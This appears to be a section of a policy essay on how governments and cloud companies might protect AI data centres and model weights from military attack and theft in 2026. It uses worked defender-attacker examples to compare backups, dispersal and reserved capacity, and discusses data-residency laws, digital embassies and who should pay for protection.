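A government or cloud company would soon run out of money if it tried to buy every defence described so far, from spare transformers to RAND's secure inference centre. Defenders usually choose what to protect by estimating how likely each part is to fail and how much harm its failure would do. This works for fires and storms but works badly against an attacker, who can see what has been protected and attack something else.

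### Two sites and one unit of protection

Suppose a defender has two sites and would lose 10 if the first failed and 6 if the second did. It has one unit of protection to divide between them, with a share s going to the first site and 1 − s to the second. If a site is hit, its chance of failing is 1 minus its share.

An accident is equally likely to hit either site, so

expected loss = ½ × 10 × (1 − s) + ½ × 6 × s = 5 − 2s

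The loss is lowest when s is 1, so the defender should protect only the first site. An attacker who sees the defences will hit whichever site promises more damage, so

expected loss = the larger of 10 × (1 − s) and 6 × s

This is lowest when the two are equal, at s = 10/16 = 0.625.

| Share for the first site | Expected loss from an accident | Expected loss from an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
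| 0.625 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 |

The best plan for accidents is the worst of the three against an attacker, who attacks the unprotected second site. Splitting protection equally is also a mistake, because it leaves the more valuable site too exposed. If the defender also owned a third site worth 3, it should leave that site unprotected, since the attacker can already expect 3.75 from attacking either of the others.

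Operations researchers call this a defender-attacker model, because the defender moves first and the attacker responds. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, used this and related models to study whole systems such as pipelines and power grids. Their fullest version adds a third stage, in which the defender runs whatever survives the attack:

min over w, max over x, min over y, of the cost of running the system

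The reasoning starts from the last stage, in which the operator responds to an attack x by choosing the operating plan y that runs what is left at the lowest cost. The attacker foresees this response and picks the x that makes that cost highest. The defender foresees both choices and picks the defences w. The model accounts for Olson's substitution because y includes every way of rerouting work and rationing what remains.

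Brown and colleagues tested the method on a hypothetical grid with 69 power lines, where the attacker could cut four lines and the defender could protect eight. With no protection, the worst attack cost about $915,000 an hour. The best plan reduced the worst-case cost to $421,000 an hour, and protected only two of the four lines cut in that attack. Protecting all four and then choosing the best four others left the worst-case cost 28% higher, at $538,000, because this plan prepares for an attack that the enemy will no longer make once those lines are protected.

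The same problem affects ranked lists of assets, including those that CARVER produces. Brown and colleagues point out that the best set of assets to protect can change completely when the budget grows by one item, so a defender can't just protect assets in ranked order until the money runs out. For example, a town with one bomb-disposal truck would station it in the centre, but with two trucks it might leave the centre empty.

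These models assume a very well-informed attacker. Iran probably did not know what the AWS sites were running, so a defender in the Gulf who planned for an all-knowing enemy would have been overcautious. Brown and colleagues defend the assumption as prudent, since a plan that holds against a fully informed attacker should do no worse against an ignorant one. Such a plan may still cost more than necessary.

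### When the attacker's aim is unclear

The problem is harder when attackers value the sites differently from the defender. Suppose the first site mainly serves an army and the second mainly serves businesses. The defender still loses 10 from a successful attack on the first site and 6 from one on the second, but a military attacker values the sites at 10 and 2, and an economic attacker values them at 2 and 10. Each attacker multiplies the value it places on each site by the chance of success, and attacks the site with the higher result.

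| Share for the first site | Loss if the attacker is military | Loss if economic | Average if both are equally likely | Average if economic is three times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| 0.625 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 4.1 |

A defender with no idea which attacker it will face can choose 0.625 and expect to lose 3.75 either way. A correct guess lowers its average loss a little, but good intelligence lowers it more. If both attackers are equally likely but the defender finds out in time which one it faces, it can choose 0.8 or 0.2 accordingly, and its average loss falls to 1.6.

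*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) studies a general version of this problem and finds that a defender may be better off leaving a site less secure, even if more security is free. In the example, suppose the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and an ally offers extra protection that would raise the first site's share to 0.9 without reducing the second's. The military attacker would then switch to the second site, and the defender's loss from that attack would rise from 2 to 4.8. The average loss would rise from 3.4 to 4.8, so the defender should refuse the offer.

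When there are many similar sites, protecting them one at a time achieves little. Suppose an enemy will attack one of 100 data centres, each worth $1 billion to the defender. Halving the damage at a single site saves almost nothing, because the attacker will pick one of the other 99. The saving would be $5 million (1/100 × $500 million) only if the attacker still chose at random. Bier's *Choosing What to Protect* (2005) concludes that a defender should concentrate on a few unusually attractive targets or make attacks in general more costly. Powell's *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007) also considers spending that protects every site at once, such as intelligence. For AI infrastructure, this could include early warning of drones or better security for the control software that many sites share.

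Whether to publicise defences depends on whether they can be divided among sites. Bier and colleagues found that a defender usually gains by letting the attacker see them, since visible protection steers attacks towards less valuable sites. But their result assumes that the defender can divide protection as finely as it likes, and an air-defence battery can't be divided. In the first example, if one battery fully protects one site and the attacker can see it, the attacker will hit the other, and the expected loss is at least 6. If the defender secretly moves the battery between the sites and keeps it at the first 62.5% of the time, the expected loss is again 3.75.

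Secrecy also matters when the defender knows about a weakness that the attacker doesn't. Powell's *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007) explains that extra protection makes a weak site safer but can also reveal that the site is weak. For example, if a cloud company suddenly built walls around one plain building, attackers could infer that the building was vulnerable.

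### Comparing the main measures

The models help a defender decide where to spend, but not what to buy. The evidence for the main options is uneven.

| Measure | Mainly protects against | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backups in other regions or countries | Permanent loss of data and models | Low for storage, but each copy needs guarding | Strong |
| Capacity reserved for essential work | Loss of vital services when several sites fail | Other customers lose service | Moderate |
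| Dispersal | One strike disabling everything | More buildings, staff and network links | Moderate |
| Spare equipment | Long repairs | Buying and storing it | Moderate, mostly from power grids |
| Hardening and air defence | Damage to a particular place | High, and attackers may go elsewhere | Mixed |
| Separating military from civilian work | Harm to civilians from attacks on an army | Less sharing of spare capacity | Thin |

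Backups come first because they are cheap and have worked. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, AWS said in September that most customers of its damaged Gulf sites had resumed operations elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy. Yandex customers who used the company's backup tools lost no data. Cloud storage costs very roughly $25 per terabyte a month, so a spare copy of a 2-terabyte model might cost $50 a month. Backups also help after a fire or a software fault, so they are worth buying even if no enemy attacks.

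A backup can't answer requests until somebody loads it onto working machines, and spare machines are expensive. *Securing the Stack* (2026), from the Washington think tank American Security Project, describes the most cautious design, in which the owner duplicates the whole system, including the AI chips. An owner who needs four sites' worth of capacity would have to build eight. Five would be enough to survive the loss of any one site, at a quarter of the extra cost. But the report estimates that only about 1% of data centre capacity is available, so an owner who hasn't arranged a reserve in advance probably won't find one during a war.

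Reserving existing capacity for essential work is cheaper than buying extra chips, but the company's other customers lose service. Capacity that would otherwise sit idle can run experiments until an emergency. Brown and colleagues recommend looking for secondary benefits like this one, because an owner is more willing to pay for a reserve that earns money.

Dispersal works best against an attacker with few weapons. Splitting a site worth 10 into four sites worth 2.5 each cuts the damage a single strike can do to a quarter, even with no other protection. But an attacker with four cheap drones can still destroy all four sites. Dispersal also doesn't protect against an attack on control software that the sites share, and Germany's experience with aircraft factories suggests that it can greatly reduce efficiency.

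Planning only for accidents can leave owners with too few spares. Suppose that ten sites each have a 5% chance of losing a transformer in a year, and that they share three spares. If the failures are independent, the chance of needing a fourth spare that year is about one in a thousand. But an attacker who destroys five transformers in one night would leave two sites waiting for a manufacturer. The spares would still save three sites a wait of a year or more, but the owners should base the number they keep on how many transformers an attacker could destroy.

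The case for hardening and air defence is harder to judge. A data centre can't be moved out of danger, as the American bombers that left Britain in October were, and even behind walls, smoke and firefighters' water can ruin equipment. Ukraine's concrete shelters for transformers are a promising precedent because they protect a small, valuable object that takes a long time to replace. Published accounts of the 2026 strikes mostly describe sites that were hit, so they probably understate how often defences worked. Unlike walls, an air defence battery covering a city protects the hospitals as well as the data centre, so it shifts less of the danger onto the neighbours.

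Separating military from civilian work reduces what an attacker with a military aim would gain from hitting a civilian site, but it does little against coercion. Iran threatened offices and an unfinished data centre, and it would presumably have done so even if the Pentagon had announced that all its work was in Virginia.

### Data residency and digital embassies

A backup in another country, the cheapest measure on the list, is sometimes illegal because data residency laws require companies to keep certain data within national borders. Governments have reasonable grounds for these laws. A foreign court can order a company to hand over data within its reach, a foreign government can cut off access during a dispute, and a regulator can inspect a building at home more easily than one abroad.

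The risk from war points the other way, as Ukraine's use of foreign clouds showed. Suppose that a war has a 2% chance of destroying everything a country stores at home, and that a foreign copy has a 3% chance of becoming unavailable for political or other reasons. A single copy is slightly safer at home. With one copy in each place, the chance of losing both is only 0.06% if the risks are independent. (They may not be, since the war could also cut the cables, though the data would then survive until somebody repaired them.)

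A law that requires a copy at home allows this arrangement unless it also bans copies abroad. Regulators can still inspect the domestic copy. Governments that want such a ban usually worry about foreign courts and spies.

A digital embassy, which is computing space in one country where another country's law applies, is meant to address that worry. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) describes several models. Estonia has a treaty with Luxembourg that gives its data centre premises there protection similar to a diplomatic mission's. Bahrain passed a law that lets approved foreign countries, including Switzerland, apply their own laws to designated cloud systems. A draft Saudi law would create three kinds of "hub", ranging from a private hub under a single guest country's law to a shared one where foreign law covers only the foreign customers' work.

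These agreements take a long time to negotiate because they have no standard legal form. The World Economic Forum also warns that a host might put its own users first when demand rises, and that a guest could become dependent on one supplier. It recommends written exit plans and regular drills. The advice is sound, though the contributors include employees of AWS and the Emirati company G42, both of which could sell this kind of capacity.

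Legal protection doesn't protect data from drone strikes. Bahrain's law could keep a Swiss company's records out of a Bahraini court, but after Iran's attacks, AWS could not restore any data stored only in its Bahrain region. A guest country should therefore choose a host that is unlikely to be in the same war. It also needs to decide what it wants to run there. A population register can probably run on a modest number of ordinary machines, but a large AI model needs scarce chips, so a treaty that guarantees only storage would leave the guest with a copy of the model that it can't run.

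### More copies, more chances of theft

Every extra copy makes it less likely that an enemy can destroy them all, and more likely that a thief can get one. If each of n copies has a chance d of destruction and a chance t of theft, and all these events are independent, then

chance of losing every copy = dⁿ

chance that someone steals at least one = 1 − (1 − t)ⁿ

Suppose d is 10%, t is 2%, and losing every copy harms the owner by 100. The last two columns show the sum of the expected harms from destruction and theft.

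| Copies | All destroyed | At least one stolen | Total harm if a theft costs 100 | Total harm if a theft costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 12 | 30 |
| 2 | 1% | 4% | 5 | 41 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.9% | 6 | 59 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 9.6% | 10 | 96 |

When theft and destruction are equally bad, two copies are best. When theft is ten times as bad, the owner should keep only one, even though it has a one in ten chance of losing it. A developer that has already published its weights has nothing left to steal, so it can make as many copies as it likes. (The numbers are invented.)

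The World Economic Forum's paper reaches a similar conclusion without numbers. It rates the cybersecurity problem as high for both centralised and distributed computing, because a central system lets an intruder do more damage at once and a distributed one gives the intruder more places to get in.

An owner can avoid much of this conflict by making the backup harder to steal than the running copy. The running copy is more exposed because the machines need the weights in usable form, while a backup can stay encrypted and disconnected, with the key stored elsewhere. If that lowers the backup's chance of theft to 0.1%, the total harm in the last column is about 22 for one running copy and one backup, compared with 30 for a single copy. The owner must protect the key as carefully as the backup, since the backup is useless without it.

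Sealed backups are enough for a developer that can wait a few days to recover, but a company that serves customers from thirty regions, or an army that needs a second site within minutes, needs several running copies. The army could reduce the danger to its best weights by using a smaller, less valuable model at its backup site. The company could keep its newest model in a few well-guarded places and offer an older one everywhere else. In exchange, the army would have a worse model in an emergency, and the company would offer a worse service in some regions.

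Governments face a similar choice, because making an AI project hard to destroy could also alarm a rival that relies on being able to stop it, as MAIM's supporters fear.

### Who should pay

Private owners may protect AI infrastructure less than the public would want, because other people bear much of the loss. IAPS argued this about stolen weights, and it applies to outages too. Suppose losing a site would cost its owner $20 million and everyone else $80 million, and a $5 million backup system would reduce the chance of that loss by 10 percentage points. On average, the backup would save the owner $2 million and society as a whole $10 million, so it is worth building, but the owner won't build it. Gekker and colleagues therefore want public investment in security measures that companies can't justify commercially, and Brown and colleagues suggest subsidies, tax changes or regulation.

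Bier adds that owners can also spend too much on protection. Suppose the same owner can build a fence for $1.5 million that lowers its own risk by 10 points but sends the attacker to an identical site next door. The fence saves the owner $2 million, so the owner builds it, and society has spent $1.5 million without reducing the total risk. The neighbour then builds a fence too, and Bier calls the result a "security race". The claim that firms underinvest is therefore convincing for backups, reserved capacity and shared warnings, which reduce the total damage, but much weaker for fences and guards. A government with limited money should subsidise the measures that reduce total damage and let owners pay for their own fences.

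Insurers could correct some of this, because an insurer that covers many sites gains nothing when an attack moves from one customer to another. But insurance for data centres in the Gulf has become more expensive, and an owner that can't get affordable cover won't benefit from an insurer's wider view.

The US government lists 16 critical infrastructure sectors, each overseen by a federal agency. The American Security Project wants AI data centres to become the seventeenth. According to its June report, no agency currently has the lead when someone attacks a data centre, and owners often don't have to report break-ins. Cloud services that handle the most sensitive federal work must keep backup capacity, but the rule doesn't cover commercial data centres that run AI for privately owned power or water companies. The proposal would bring minimum security standards and mandatory incident reporting.

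The report also recommends at least $500 billion of additional investment in computing by 2030, and $2 billion for cyber and physical defences. The $2 billion figure looks doubtful, because the source the report cites for it is a general guide to data centre construction costs. The emphasis on capacity over defences is easier to support, because spare capacity is useful whatever the attacker hits.

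Regulation has costs that its supporters sometimes overlook. If compliance costs every operator $5 million a year, a company with $1 billion in revenue loses 0.5% of it and one with $25 million loses 20%. Small operators might sell to large ones, leaving more of the country's work under the same control software. The American Security Project itself complains that overlapping rules slow construction and concentrate the market. New standards would help only if they replaced some of the old ones. Central spending can also go to the wrong places. Bier describes how American counterterrorism grants guaranteed every state a minimum share, and a fund for the cities at highest risk grew from seven cities to 80 in about a year.

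Governments can also try to deter attacks by threatening a response. Gekker and colleagues propose that the United States prepare a detailed, secret policy for responding to attacks on AI companies, with measures including sanctions and diplomatic penalties, and publish a shorter, vaguer version. The experts they consulted ranked this first for importance, but it didn't make their list of the ten most cost-effective ideas. American agencies can usually identify who carried out a major cyberattack, but proving it in public is harder. Publishing the policy might also draw attention to which assets matter most.

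In the two-site example, protection and the threat of retaliation can together deter an attack. Suppose the attacker expects to lose 4 from retaliation. If the defender has divided its protection well, the attacker can gain at most 3.75 and will not attack. If the defender has put all its protection into the first site, the attacker can gain 6 from the second and will attack despite the retaliation. If the attacker expected to lose 7, the defender could deter it with less than a third of its protection. But threats have little effect between countries already at war. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex, for example, did not stop Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centres.

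### The position in December 2026

Europe moved earlier than the United States to give data centres formal status. Britain designated them as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The European Union's 2022 NIS2 directive requires cloud and data centre companies to manage security risks and report serious incidents. The largest can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Both measures were mainly responses to cyberattacks and accidents, and neither provides companies with air defence.

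The most concrete new requirements in the United States are the reliability standards that NERC sent to federal regulators in November. They are meant to protect the grid from data centres that disconnect suddenly, so they do little to protect data centres from an enemy. Congress also told the Defense Department to study how to deter cyberattacks on military data systems and the infrastructure behind them, and the study is due this month. The law is even less clear for American data centres abroad. According to the American Security Project, no law defines what the US government owes a private owner whose data centre is attacked, or who is liable when the service stops.

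Russia has gone furthest in ordering companies to reserve computing capacity for emergencies. President Putin signed the decree requiring this three weeks after Yandex lost its third site.
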